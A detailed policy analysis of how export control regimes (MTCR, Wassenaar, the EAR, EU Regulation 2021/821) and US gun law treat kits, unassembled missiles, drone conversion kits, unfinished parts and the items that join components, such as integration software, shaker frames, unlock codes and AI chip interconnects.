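A supplier who cannot hide a controlled part inside a larger product can instead try shipping a controlled product in pieces. The licensing officer must then decide whether the crates hold a missile or only missile parts. Similar questions arise with a kit that turns a crewed aircraft into a drone, and with a metal part that still needs its last few holes. The buyer only has to assemble the crated missile, but needs an aircraft to use the conversion kit and a workshop to finish the metal part.

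No export control regime appears to have a general rule on when a kit counts as the finished item. The MTCR Annex has general notes on software, technology and Category I items inside other systems, but none on kits. Officers rely instead on the wording of individual entries and on national interpretations.

### When a missile or machine arrives in pieces

Item 1 of the Annex covers "complete rocket systems". An officer would probably treat a rocket as complete if all its parts were in one consignment, since the buyer would only need to assemble them. The Annex does not settle this question, but it rarely matters for the largest pieces, because rocket stages, large motors and accurate guidance sets are in Category I by themselves.

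Whether a set of parts counts as the assembled item matters more for subsystems than for complete missiles. A solid-fuelled motor with a total impulse of 1.2 million newton-seconds is in Category I if it is usable in an Item 1 missile, but its case and nozzle (Item 3) and its propellant (Item 4) are in Category II. If the licensing officer regards the three together as a motor, the strong presumption of denial applies. Otherwise, the officer judges each on its merits, although an order for all three would be a good reason for suspicion.

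A few entries in the Annex do prevent a supplier from escaping control by leaving something out. The entry for motion simulators, which makers use to test guidance equipment, covers only those designed to take sliprings or similar devices that carry power and signals to the moving table. A note says the control applies whether or not these devices are fitted at the time of export, so a supplier can't avoid it by sending them later. By contrast, the entry for hybrid analogue-digital computers applies only if the supplier provides the computer with listed software for designing or simulating missiles.

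The assembly instructions can also need a licence. The Annex counts assembly as a phase of production and lists the technology for producing Item 1 missiles in Category I. A supplier who sends a crated missile with an assembly manual is therefore exporting production technology as well as hardware. If the supplier also provides specially designed assembly jigs and integrates them into an installation, the installation may count as a production facility, which the Guidelines forbid members to transfer at all.

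American rules deal with unassembled machines more directly, but only in part. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 770*, a set of official interpretations of the EAR, uses bearings as its example. A bearing shipped as a component of a complete "knocked-down" machine counts as part of that machine, so the exporter needs whatever licence the machine requires. A spare bearing in the same consignment is classified as a bearing, even if it is identical to one in the machine.

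This rule can loosen a control as well as tighten it. If the machine is unlisted, its bearings need no licence of their own, even if the same bearings would need one as spares. For parts inside an assembled machine, the bureau limits the equivalent allowance by referring to parts normal for the machine and to incorporation that is not used to evade a licence. The passage on knocked-down machines has no such limit and mentions only bearings, so an exporter of other unassembled goods has to reason by analogy.

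The interpretation on numerical controls, the units that steer machine tools, leaves a wider gap. A computer fitted with motion control boards may need a licence as a numerical control unit even if neither the computer nor the boards would need one separately. A supplier could therefore ship the computer and the boards separately as unlisted goods. Similarly, an exporter who ships a machine tool without its control unit classifies the tool "without regard to the other parts of a possible system". The EAR also prohibit transactions intended to evade them, but the authorities would have to prove that the supplier split the order for that reason.

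Part 770 also covers the reverse case, in which a weapon becomes scrap. Goods from the Munitions List count as scrap only after someone has mangled, crushed or cut them beyond any possibility of restoration, except for cartridge and shell cases, which have their own rules. Taking a weapon apart is not enough, because the next owner could reassemble it.

### The customs rule on unassembled articles

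Customs authorities have a general rule of the kind that the export control regimes lack. They classify traded goods under a common nomenclature, the Harmonized System, mainly to decide which tariff applies. The WCO's *General rules for the interpretation of the harmonized system*, published by the World Customs Organization, contains Rule 2(a), which has two parts:

1. An incomplete or unfinished article counts as the finished article if it already has the finished article's "essential character". A bicycle without its saddle and tyres can still be a bicycle.
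2. A complete article that arrives unassembled or disassembled counts as the assembled article. The same applies to an incomplete article that passes the first test.

The difficulty of assembly does not matter. The importer may need to bolt, rivet or weld the components together, but the components themselves must already be finished. Customs officers classify surplus components separately.

The EU Court of Justice held in 1994 that an article counts as unassembled when all its parts are presented for customs clearance at the same time, according to the judgment's text on Lexploria, a legal research site.

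Export licensing authorities do not have to follow the customs classification, but the rule gives a clear idea of what a general kit rule could do. Applied to rockets, it would probably give these results:

| Shipment | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| All the parts of a liquid-fuelled rocket, ready to bolt and weld together | A rocket |
| The same parts without the nose cone | A rocket, if what is there has its essential character |
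| Parts for four rockets and two extra engines | Four rockets and two engines |
| The engine in March and the tanks in April | An engine and some tanks |
| A solid-fuelled motor's empty case, its nozzle and the ingredients of its propellant | Separate goods |

The last result follows from the ban on further work, because the buyer would have to mix the propellant, cast it into the case and cure it, which is manufacturing rather than assembly. A customs-style rule would therefore help with a liquid-fuelled engine in pieces but not with the solid-fuelled motor described earlier, where the Annex is less clear.

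The requirement that everything arrive together is a more serious weakness for export control. An importer of bicycles has little reason to wait months for the pedals, but a missile programme may accept the delay, and may order from suppliers in several countries so that no single authority sees the whole set. A kit rule works only if someone can see enough of the pieces at once. The main argument for also listing each important component is that the listing applies regardless of when the other components arrive.

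### Missile parts on the way to Yemen

In January 2024, United States Central Command announced that American forces had seized Iranian-made missile components from a dhow near the coast of Somalia. The shipment was bound for the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. Central Command listed propulsion, guidance and warhead components for medium-range ballistic missiles and anti-ship cruise missiles, and parts associated with air defence. In July 2025 it reported that Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis had intercepted more than 750 tons of munitions and equipment, including cruise and other missiles, warheads, seekers and hundreds of drone engines.

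Whether the 2024 cargo amounted to complete missiles depends on facts the announcement did not give, such as whether the components matched one another and whether anything essential was missing. Under the customs rule, the contents of a single crate could change the answer. The question would matter much less under the MTCR Annex, because a guidance set or rocket engine for a medium-range missile would very probably be a complete subsystem by itself.

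Neither classification determined what happened to the cargo, since Iran is not a member of the MTCR and the smugglers presumably never applied for a licence. The cargo was illegal even in pieces, because the arms embargo that the United Nations Security Council imposed on the Houthis in 2015 covers weapons, military equipment and their spare parts. The seizures are good evidence that suppliers send missiles in pieces, but weak evidence that they do so to exploit a gap in a control list, since a large missile is also hard to fit into a dhow.

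### Kits that convert crewed aircraft into drones

Unlike a crated missile, a conversion kit never contains the finished item. It might consist of an autopilot, actuators that move an aircraft's controls, a satellite navigation receiver and software. The buyer supplies the aircraft, which may be an ordinary civil model that needs no licence.

This possibility worried non-proliferation specialists in the early 2000s. Dennis Gormley and Richard Speier argued in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles* that loopholes in the MTCR let aerospace firms sell flight management systems specifically designed to turn small crewed aircraft, including kit-built hobby aircraft, into self-guided armed drones. They also thought that a country or terrorist group could readily use recent advances in dual-use technology, such as satellite navigation, to develop a crude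 cruise missile.

The second argument partly weakens the case for controlling kits. If the main components are on general sale, a determined buyer can assemble a conversion kit without ordering one. But a ready-made kit saves the buyer from having to choose components and make them work together in a particular aircraft, so a control can still delay a buyer, even if it cannot stop one who has good engineers.

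The Annex now has three notes on converted aircraft. Two cover software specially designed or modified to integrate the conversion equipment with the aircraft, or to operate the aircraft as a drone. The third covers flight control systems, equipment and valves designed or modified to let a crewed aircraft fly unmanned. How strictly a government must treat a piece of the kit depends on what the converted aircraft could carry:

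| Piece of the kit | Converted aircraft carries 500 kg to 300 km | Converted aircraft reaches 300 km with a lighter payload |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion software | Item 1, Category I | Item 19, Category II |
| Flight control equipment | Item 10, Category II | Outside Item 10 |
| Flight instruments with an autopilot | Item 9, Category II | Item 9, Category II |

For a heavy aircraft, the software thus faces a strong presumption of denial, while the hardware it operates does not. This difference may disappear in practice if the supplier sends both together. Under the rule on systems that contain Category I items, an officer who regards the kit as a "system" would put all of it in Category I, because the buyer can usually copy the software.

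The notes close much of the gap, but not all of it, for the small aircraft that Gormley and Speier worried about. If a converted aircraft could carry 200 kilograms for 800 kilometres, the conversion software would need a licence under Item 19 and the autopilot would need one under Item 9. The actuators and other flight control equipment would fall outside Item 10, which covers only the heavier class.

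Two exceptions for crewed aircraft complicate the controls further. Exporters may supply Item 10 equipment as part of a crewed aircraft, so a firm might install the actuators, leave the pilot's seat in place and call the result a crewed aircraft. An officer could answer that an aircraft able to fly with or without a pilot is already a drone, but the Annex does not explicitly cover this case. The entry for remote-control equipment also exempts equipment designed or modified for crewed aircraft. The drafters probably had ordinary aircraft radios in mind, but the wording arguably also covers a remote-control unit built to fit a crewed aircraft.

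Entry 9.A.12 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's dual-use list covers conversion kits more simply. It lists drones that can fly beyond the operator's natural vision for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can also cope with strong gusts. It also lists equipment and components specially designed to convert a crewed aircraft or airship into such a drone. The entry sets no minimum payload, so it can also cover the actuators for the small aircraft.

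The entry's weakness is that "specially designed" is undefined. If it means designed solely for the controlled use, an actuator that can push either a control stick or a factory lever is not covered. The wording in the MTCR's note on flight control equipment is "designed or modified", which would still cover the actuator, but only for the heavier class of aircraft.

### Parts one manufacturing step short of completion

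A supplier might also ship a part before it is finished. If a fin needs a licence only once it is drilled and polished, the supplier can leave the drilling to the buyer's workshop.

Category ML16 of the Wassenaar munitions list covers forgings (metal shaped by a press or hammer), castings (metal set in a mould) and other unfinished products specially designed for several categories of military goods, including missiles. It applies once the product is identifiable by its material composition, geometry or function.

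The United States applies a similar rule to the 600 series of military goods on the Commerce list. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an unfinished product falls under the same entry as the finished one when its mechanical properties, material composition, geometry or function make it "clearly identifiable" as a listed item. The rule applies to hardware, including forgings, castings, extrusions and machined bodies.

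The unfinished part therefore takes its status from the finished part. If a forging for a military aircraft bracket has the bracket's distinctive outline, it needs the same licence as the bracket. A rough bolt for the same aircraft presumably does not, because the definition of "specially designed" excludes the finished bolt. A plain steel bar that could become either part is not yet identifiable as anything on the list.

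"Clearly identifiable" doesn't specify who must be able to identify the item. An aircraft engineer may recognise a forging that a customs officer takes for an ordinary piece of metal. The rule is easier for the manufacturer to apply, because it has the drawings and knows the next step, so the rule will probably work better as a duty on honest exporters than as a test at the border.

The customs rule is narrower, treating a "blank" as the finished article only if it has the article's approximate shape and, except in rare cases, can be used only to make that article. The WCO gives the example of a plastic bottle preform, a tube with a threaded neck, which a bottling plant later expands to full size. Ordinary bars, discs and tubes do not qualify. A forging that could become either a civil or a military bracket would probably not be a blank for the military one, but a control list might still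 cover it because of its material or function.

The MTCR Annex has no comparable general rule, though its controls on materials have some of the same effect. Its entry for maraging steel covers tubular forms that are strong enough and usable in a rocket, if their inner diameter is at least 270 millimetres and their walls are no thicker than 50 millimetres. A 300-millimetre tube with 10-millimetre walls can therefore need a licence long before a factory turns it into a motor case. A solid bar of the same steel falls outside the entry, which lists only sheet, plate and tube.

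### Bondi v. VanDerStok

American gun law raises the same issues at a smaller scale. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires firearms dealers to hold a federal licence, check buyers' backgrounds and keep records, and it requires manufacturers to add serial numbers. Some companies sold kits for building a gun at home and argued that these rules did not apply because a kit was not a firearm. Police submitted about 1,600 untraceable guns to the federal government in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. Vanderstok* (2025).

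The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded in 2022 with a rule that brought some kits under the Act. Manufacturers and hobbyists challenged the rule before it took effect. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with them that no kit could be a firearm, no matter how complete it was or how quickly a buyer could assemble it.

The Supreme Court reversed that judgment 7–2 on 26 March 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, derived two requirements from the Act. There must be a "weapon", and it must be able to fire a projectile by means of an explosive, be designed to do so, or be readily convertible to that use.

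He tested both on a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which contains every component of a semi-automatic pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes using common tools and YouTube videos.

The majority's first reason for calling this kit a weapon is that people often use the name of a manufactured object before it is finished, provided that its intended function is clear. In passages quoted by the Independent Institute, Gorsuch gives the examples of a rifle taken apart for cleaning and an IKEA table that still needs hours of assembly, and adds that few people would call a pile of unfinished logs a table. The Act also treats a starter gun as a weapon, even though someone must convert it before it can fire a projectile.

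The kit also met the second requirement by comparison with the starter gun. The Act treats a starter gun as readily convertible, and completing the kit took no more time, skill or special equipment than converting one.

The majority accepted that some kits might be too incomplete or too cumbersome to assemble for the ATF to regulate but, according to SCOTUSblog, saw no need to decide where that point lies. The challengers had argued that the ATF could not regulate any kits, so the government only had to show that some qualified.

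The ATF's test for "readily" considers the time, ease, expertise and equipment that a kit requires, and whether the buyer can get any missing parts. That last factor is useful for assessing kits in general. A pistol kit missing only a spring that hardware shops sell is nearly complete in practice, while a kit missing a part that only one factory makes may be worthless.

The Court also upheld the rule's coverage of some unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that hold a gun's firing mechanism. The Act already treats a finished frame or receiver as a firearm even when a dealer sells it alone, much as the MTCR lists complete subsystems. The ATF excludes an object until it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon, and gives raw forgings and castings as examples of excluded objects. The export rule for the 600 series also uses the phrase "clearly identifiable", but it expressly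 includes forgings and castings that meet its test.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the kits "themselves do not meet the statutory definition" (quoted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Supreme Court upholds Biden administration’s limits on ‘ghost guns’*, 2025). Justice Samuel Alito also dissented. With a strict line between guns and parts, every seller would know in advance which products the Act covers, but a seller could also avoid the Act by leaving the buyer a few minutes' work. That result is hard to reconcile with a law that expressly covers starter guns.

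The challengers also raised an objection that applies to any rule based on conversion. If a part counts as whatever someone can convert it into, they argued, the receiver of an ordinary AR-15 rifle might count as the receiver of a machine gun, which the law restricts more heavily. The government replied that it does not, and the majority found nothing in its own reasoning that would let the ATF treat AR-15 receivers that way.

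### Completeness, time and skill, and intent

*VanDerStok* interprets one domestic law, so it does not change any export rule. Its criteria are still useful for comparison, because the majority combined three considerations that the trade rules mostly use separately:

| Rule | Completeness | Time and skill | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs Rule 2(a) | The pieces have the article's essential character and arrive together | Difficulty of assembly is irrelevant, but further manufacture is not allowed | Not a criterion |
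| MTCR notes on conversion | One piece of a kit is enough | Not a criterion | The piece was designed or modified for conversion |
| EAR rule on unfinished 600 series goods | The product is clearly identifiable as a listed item | Not a criterion | Matters only if the entry for the finished item requires it |
| Gun Control Act in *VanDerStok* | A kit with every component can qualify | No more than a starter gun requires | The kit's function as a weapon is obvious |

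Completeness is the easiest of these to check, since an officer can compare the shipment with a parts list. But if a rule covers only kits with every part, a supplier can avoid it by leaving out one screw. The customs test of essential character prevents this, though people can disagree about which parts are essential.

The time and skill needed to finish a kit are a better guide to the danger, but they depend on the buyer. Twenty-one minutes is a sensible measure for a product that anyone can order by post. A government's missile programme employs engineers and can wait for months, so it may have no trouble with a kit that a hobbyist couldn't assemble. For exports to such buyers, the customs approach of disregarding the difficulty of assembly seems better. It would also be reasonable to disregard routine machining, as the rules on unfinished military goods in effect do.

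Intent is easier to prove for a kit than for a single part, because someone has chosen the pieces to fit together, and the kit often has a manual or a name such as "Buy Build Shoot". This evidence disappears when the buyer orders the same pieces from five suppliers, each of which can truthfully say that it sold an ordinary component.

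## Controls on what joins parts together

A buyer who orders ordinary components from several suppliers still has to make them work as one system. In a rocket, for example, the engine must respond to the guidance set, the stages must separate at the right moment, and someone must test the whole assembly. Export control lists therefore also cover many of the things needed to combine parts into a system, including connectors, test fixtures, integration software and design know-how.

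Some of these joints are hardware. The MTCR Annex lists interstages, which connect one rocket stage to the next, and the mechanisms that release them, which may contain explosive bolts or ball locks. It also lists electrical connectors specially designed for use between stages or between a rocket and its payload. Such items are small but hard to do without, as the snapped electrical pins in one of India's failed launches showed.

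### Integration software and know-how

Entry 1.D.2 of the Annex covers software specially designed or modified to coordinate more than one subsystem of an Item 1 missile or drone. This software is in Category I, so it faces a strong presumption of denial even when the equipment it coordinates does not. A cruise missile that can carry 500 kilograms to 300 kilometres shows the difference:

| Program | Entry | Tier |
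|---|---|---|
| Runs the turbojet engine | 3.D.2 | Category II |
| Moves the control surfaces | 10.D.1 | Category II |
| Coordinates the engine with the control surfaces | 1.D.2 | Category I |
| Does the same in a missile with the same range but a lighter payload | 19.D.1 | Category II |

The third row assumes that an engine and a flight control system both count as subsystems, a word the Annex does not define. If the word covered only the complete subsystems in Item 2, a turbojet would not qualify. The wider reading seems more natural, because Item 2 uses "complete" to specify the narrower group.

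The Annex does not explain why the coordinating program ranks above the programs it coordinates. A likely reason is that writing that program requires knowing how the whole missile behaves, so a buyer who receives it also receives much of that knowledge.

Item 9 contains three more entries for integration software, all in Category II. One of them concerns integrated navigation systems, which combine an inertial sensor with an outside source such as a satellite receiver. The Annex notes that this software commonly uses Kalman filtering, a method of combining uncertain estimates that gives more weight to the more reliable one. If the two errors are independent, the combined error follows from:

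1 ÷ combined error² = 1 ÷ first error² + 1 ÷ second error²

The Annex lists integrated navigation systems designed or modified for a missile if they are accurate to 200 metres or better. Suppose one sensor has an error of 300 metres and another 250 metres. Neither meets that standard alone, but software that combines their readings reduces the error to about 192 metres.

Most of the Annex's technology entries depend on a listed piece of equipment, but two entries in Item 10 cover design technology for integration. The first is for integrating a drone's fuselage, engine and wings to improve its aerodynamics. The second is for combining a rocket's flight control, guidance and propulsion data in one flight management system. An engineer who advises a foreign drone maker on matching a wing to an engine may therefore need a licence, even if both parts are unlisted.

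MTCR entry 16.D.1 covers software "specially designed" for modelling, simulating or integrating the design of missiles and their main subsystems. Under the MTCR's definition, "specially designed" software has no other use, so the entry does not cover a general engineering package that can simulate both a missile and a racing car.

### Equipment that combines smaller machines

A shaker is a machine that vibrates equipment to find out whether it will survive a flight. The Annex lists shakers that can exert a force of at least 50 kilonewtons and are usable in a listed vibration test system. The force limits how heavy a test object can be:

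force = moving mass × acceleration

At 10 times the acceleration of gravity, a 50-kilonewton shaker can move about 510 kilograms, including its own moving parts, while a 20-kilonewton shaker can move only about 204 kilograms.

A laboratory could buy three 20-kilonewton shakers and mount them under one large test object. To get their full force, it would need a frame that spreads the load and electronics that keep the shakers in step, since a shaker pushing up partly cancels one pulling down. Entry 15.B.1.d covers this joining equipment if it is designed to combine several shakers into a system with an effective force of at least 50 kilonewtons. Assuming that everything is usable for testing missiles, the results are:

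| Shipment | Force | Listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Three 20 kN shakers, shipped alone | 20 kN each | No |
| Frame and electronics designed to combine all three | Up to 60 kN | Yes |
| Frame and electronics that can combine only two of them | Up to 40 kN | No |
| One 55 kN shaker | 55 kN | Yes |

Under this entry, small shakers, which have many civil uses, can be traded freely. Splitting an order between suppliers does not avoid the control, because the joining equipment needs a licence even when it ships without shakers. A supplier could try to sell a frame for two shakers and let the buyer extend it. But if that frame also accepts 30-kilonewton shakers, two of them would provide 60 kilonewtons, so an officer could treat the frame as listed.

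The Annex treats some test chambers similarly. It lists chambers that simulate high altitude or extreme temperatures if they contain a shaker of a certain strength or are "designed or modified" to take one. According to a technical note, "designed or modified" means that the chamber has a suitable interface, such as a sealing device. A chamber without a shaker can therefore need a licence because it has an interface for one.

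### Paired controls and unlocking keys

Entry 16.A.1 is a paired control because it covers hybrid analogue-digital computers only when they come with the software in 16.D.1. The software needs a licence either way, so the pairing exempts computers sold without it. The drawback is that a supplier who ships the two separately may need a licence only for the software.

The entry for digital vibration-test controllers also depends on a pairing. It covers fast controllers "combined with" specially designed test software, so a controller sold without the software appears to fall outside it.

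The Nuclear Suppliers Group takes a more careful approach to frequency changers, which set the speed of electric motors. Many factories use them, but fast and precise models can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The UK government's December 2025 list, which includes the group's entry, covers models that supply at least 40 volt-amperes of multiphase power at 600 hertz or more and hold the frequency to within 0.2%.

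A manufacturer may build one model for all its customers and use software to hold most units below 600 hertz. The list exempts these units if the customer can remove the restriction only by returning the unit to the manufacturer, or by obtaining special software or a code, both of which are also on the list. If a customer could raise the limit from a front-panel menu, the exemption would not apply.

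This arrangement puts the licence requirement on the few customers who want the higher speed. Their requests are also informative, since a food factory with a 50-hertz conveyor has no reason to ask for the code. The weakness is that the capable hardware has already left the country. If one code unlocks every unit, a leak makes thousands of exempt machines capable of the controlled performance at once. A code tied to one serial number would limit the damage, but the entry does not require that.

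The MTCR treats software updates similarly. Approval to export an item also covers later fixes for defects, as long as they do not otherwise improve the item's capability or performance.

### How the lists count linked processors

Computers are harder to control by individual performance, because an engineer can connect many modest processors to make a powerful machine. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) therefore uses a measure called adjusted peak performance, or APP:

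APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second)

The operations are additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. A computer with a result above 70 needs a licence.

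An invented vector processor that performs 10 trillion such operations per second scores 9. Seven of them score 63 and eight score 72, but the total counts only if the processors share memory through hardware:

| How the eight processors travel | Score | Listed? |
|---|---|---|
| In one computer with hardware-shared memory | 72 | Yes |
| In eight computers for the buyer to link by an ordinary network | 9 each | No |
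| On two loose boards of four, each designed to combine with the other | 36 each | Yes |

The last result comes from entry 4.A.3.c, which covers assemblies specially designed or modified to combine processors so that the total exceeds 70. The entry applies to boards below that limit only when they are shipped separately from a computer, and it exempts boards made for a product range that can never exceed 70.

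Another entry, 4.A.3.g, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of separate computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. It excludes internal wiring, passive equipment and network controllers. Without these exclusions, it could cover much ordinary office equipment, since a 100-gigabit network card transfers 12.5 gigabytes per second.

Technology and specially designed software for developing or producing a computer need a licence if the computer scores above 24, which is a lower limit than the one for the computer itself. A company can therefore export a computer that scores 50 without a licence, but needs one to export the technology or specially designed software for making it.

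The limit has to rise as civil computers improve. Wassenaar members agreed on the formula in December 2005, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into American rules, where it replaced an older count of theoretical operations. Members agreed to an increase in December 2009, and the Bureau later raised the American limit. That limit later stood at 29 and then reached 70.

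The December 2025 British list still gives 70 weighted teraflops and 2 gigabytes per second. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page lists the edition that members agreed that month as current. The plenary's public summary of that edition did not single out computers, so both figures are probably still in force.

APP measures little of what matters in AI hardware. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is at the lower-precision calculations that AI mostly uses. APP also does not add together processors in separate machines on a network, although companies usually train large models on such networks.

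### American rules on AI chips

In October 2022, the United States began requiring a licence to export an AI chip to China if the chip exceeded a limit on computing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition in effect controlled the connection between chips, which affects how well many of them work together. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 processor with the same peak computing performance but a link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could buy it without a licence.

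The United States closed this route a year later by dropping the condition on links. The revised rule used total processing performance, which adds up all the processing units in an integrated circuit:

total processing performance = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The count covers the whole integrated circuit, so a maker cannot avoid the limit by splitting the processor into several dies (separate pieces of silicon) inside one package. Two dies that each perform 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second score 2,400 apiece, and a package containing both scores 4,800, which was the new limit.

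The maker could still sell the dies in separate packages and let the buyer connect them. The rule therefore added a limit on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the dies made with advanced transistors. If each of these dies measures 400 square millimetres, the density is 6 whether they are sold together or separately. The limit was 5.92 for chips with a total processing performance of at least 1,600, so each die needed a licence even when sold separately. The density limit did not apply to chips below 1,600, so a buyer could in principle combine many small chips, though this would take more power and wiring.

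The A800 shows a general risk of controlling only the connection between parts. Each chip kept its full computing power, so slower links made a cluster less efficient but still useful. A control on links is more effective when the separate parts can do little by themselves.

### Programs with a socket for encryption

Until the end of 1996 the United States treated most encryption software as a munition. Software companies wanted to sell one version of a program worldwide, and an obvious solution was to remove the encryption and leave an interface where foreign customers could add their own. American officials held that such a program, known as "crypto with a hole", also needed an export licence.

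Kerberos is a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that verifies users on a computer network. To make an exportable version, programmers removed the encryption routines and also every instruction that called them. The result, called Bones, gave other programs something to connect to but provided no security. Australian programmers then put the calls back, added their own encryption and distributed the working system as eBones.

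The control failed in this case because the joint was easy to rebuild. The Australians had the source code of Bones, the encryption algorithm was public, and they could test each attempt on an ordinary computer. Rebuilding the joint would have been much harder with a commercial program, whose customers normally received no source code.

From 1996, Windows had a standard interface for encryption modules, but it accepted only modules that Microsoft had digitally signed. Foreign customers could therefore use the interface only with modules Microsoft had approved, and the American government could deal with Microsoft about them.

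The EAR later defined an "open cryptographic interface" as one that lets a customer or another party insert encryption without the manufacturer's help. The definition excludes interfaces with a fixed set of algorithms and general programming interfaces, which accept code of any kind and contain no encryption themselves. Without the second exclusion, the definition could cover almost any program that can load an extension, since the extension could in theory be an encryption module.

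The Wassenaar entry for encryption equipment does not use the term. It covers products designed or modified to use encryption above set strengths, such as a key longer than 56 bits for methods in which both sides use the same key. The entry applies only if the encryption is already usable or the user can activate it without a secure unlocking mechanism. A product with an empty socket probably falls outside this wording because it has no encryption to activate.

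Two other provisions partly control how parts are joined. Mass-market products are exempt only if the user cannot easily change the encryption, so a shop-bought program with strong encryption and replaceable modules may lose the exemption. The list also covers any "cryptographic activation token", an item that switches on encryption the manufacturer has securely locked. As with frequency changers, the product can be exported without a licence while the feature is locked, but the item that unlocks it needs one.

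### When a control on the joint is worthwhile

A weapons programme needs many ordinary parts but only a few things that make them work together. If governments require licences for those few things, they can leave more of the ordinary parts uncontrolled. This argument is good when few suppliers can provide the joining item, an order for it reveals what the buyer is building, and hardly anyone else wants it.

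Missile coordination software meets all three conditions, since an airline does not need a program that fires a rocket's second stage. The code for a frequency changer also fits them well. Normally only the manufacturer can issue it, and a customer who asks for it must want a speed that most factories do not need. Frames for large shakers are a weaker case, because satellite makers also test heavy objects.

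Generic joints meet none of the three criteria. For example, Rudolf Kalman published his filter in 1960, and engineering students around the world learn it. A government can control a program that adapts the filter to a particular missile's sensors, but it cannot control the underlying mathematics, and the MTCR exempts software in the public domain. Ordinary network equipment is also hard to control, because a supplier cannot tell from an order for switches whether the buyer runs a bank or simulates nuclear explosions.

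Whether a buyer can rebuild the joint depends largely on how much time and equipment a failed attempt uses up. The programmers of eBones could try again within minutes. A missile engineer can simulate much of a flight, but the final test of stage-separation software uses up a rocket. This difference is a reason to expect a control on missile integration to last longer than one on an encryption socket. It is also relevant to AI models, because developers can test ways of joining layers without destroying anything.

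These controls also harm product design. Engineers use standard interfaces so that customers can repair, replace and improve parts. When an interface needs a licence, a manufacturer may remove it or lock it for everyone, including customers with no interest in the controlled use. Foreign users of Bones received a security system with its security functions removed, although many of them presumably only wanted to protect a university network.

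The MTCR lists the most important parts being joined as well as what joins them, so a buyer who writes their own coordination software still needs a licensed engine and guidance set. The shaker and frequency-changer entries provide less of this protection because they deliberately leave smaller or restricted machines unlisted. If a buyer can build the frame or break the software lock, the list entry no longer prevents the sale, and the exporting government can intervene only if it has some other reason to stop it.

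## Unlisted parts: end-use controls and what component controls have achieved

Even a long control list leaves out most of the parts in a simple weapon. The maker of a crude drone can use commercial satellite navigation receivers and small engines, and no government could license every sale of those. So governments add end-use controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item based on what the exporter knows or has been told about its use or user.

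### When an unlisted part needs a licence in the EU

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the EU's main law on dual-use exports, has three triggers:

| What the exporter has | What follows |
|---|---|
| Notice from the authority that the item is or may be intended for a covered use | The exporter needs a licence |
| Awareness that the item is intended for a covered use | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
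| Grounds for suspecting that the item is or may be intended for a covered use | The exporter needs a licence, but only in member states that have adopted this rule |

Suppose a Dutch firm sells pumps that are not on any control list. If the Dutch authorities tell the firm in writing that its customer may be supplying a missile factory, the firm needs a licence. If one of its engineers visits the customer and sees the pump in a drawing of a missile, the firm is aware of the use and must report it. If the customer only refuses to name the end user, the firm has at most a suspicion, and its duty depends on which member state it exports from. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) collects the measures that member states have adopted under the regulation, so that exporters can check them.

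The covered uses fall into three groups. The first is chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and missiles capable of delivering them. The second is military use in a country under an arms embargo. This group includes production and test equipment, so it covers an ordinary lathe for a shell factory even though no part of the lathe ends up in a shell. The third is parts for military goods exported illegally from the EU, which stops a buyer who smuggled out a vehicle from openly ordering spares for it.

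Article 4 places the duty on the exporter but doesn't specify how thoroughly the exporter must check. The regulation's preamble calls for firms to screen their transactions, and the neighbouring article on surveillance technology refers to what an exporter learns from "its due diligence findings", a phrase that Article 4 doesn't include. A firm that asks its customers few questions is therefore less likely to become "aware" of anything. The suspicion trigger reduces this advantage, because odd payment terms or an evasive answer can create a duty.

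Britain's end-use controls for weapons of mass destruction include the suspicion trigger. According to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026), these controls also cover transfers of software and technology within the country, and transfers that a British person makes from abroad.

A member state that imposes a licence requirement under Article 4 must normally tell the other member states about the items and the end user. Otherwise, a buyer refused in one country could place the same order in another. The European Commission reports that its amendments up to December 2025 updated the item list and removed Russia from the general authorisations, so Article 4 has very probably not changed since 2021. In June 2026 the Commission began evaluating the whole regulation, as it announced in *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective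 control of exports* (2026).

### The American rule on missile end uses

The United States has a separate rule for missiles, section 744.3 of the EAR. The text in force on 12 August 2026, reproduced in the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems* (2026), applies to every item subject to the EAR, listed or not. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the item will be used in one of these ways:

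- to design, make, operate or maintain a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres, in or by a country on a list of missile concern called Country Group D:4
- to do the same for a rocket or drone of any range, anywhere in the world, that is for delivering chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (the nuclear forces of NATO members such as Britain and France are exempt)
- to do the same for any rocket or drone in or by a D:4 country, if the exporter can't determine its range or whether it is for delivering such weapons.

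The last of these makes ignorance a reason for control. Take an unlisted pump from an American firm:

| Buyer's project | Licence under section 744.3? |
|---|---|
| A research rocket with a 350-kilometre range in a D:4 country | Yes |
| A rocket in a D:4 country whose range the buyer won't disclose | Yes |
| A short-range rocket in New Zealand, meant to carry a chemical weapon | Yes |
| A 350-kilometre rocket in New Zealand with an ordinary explosive warhead | No |

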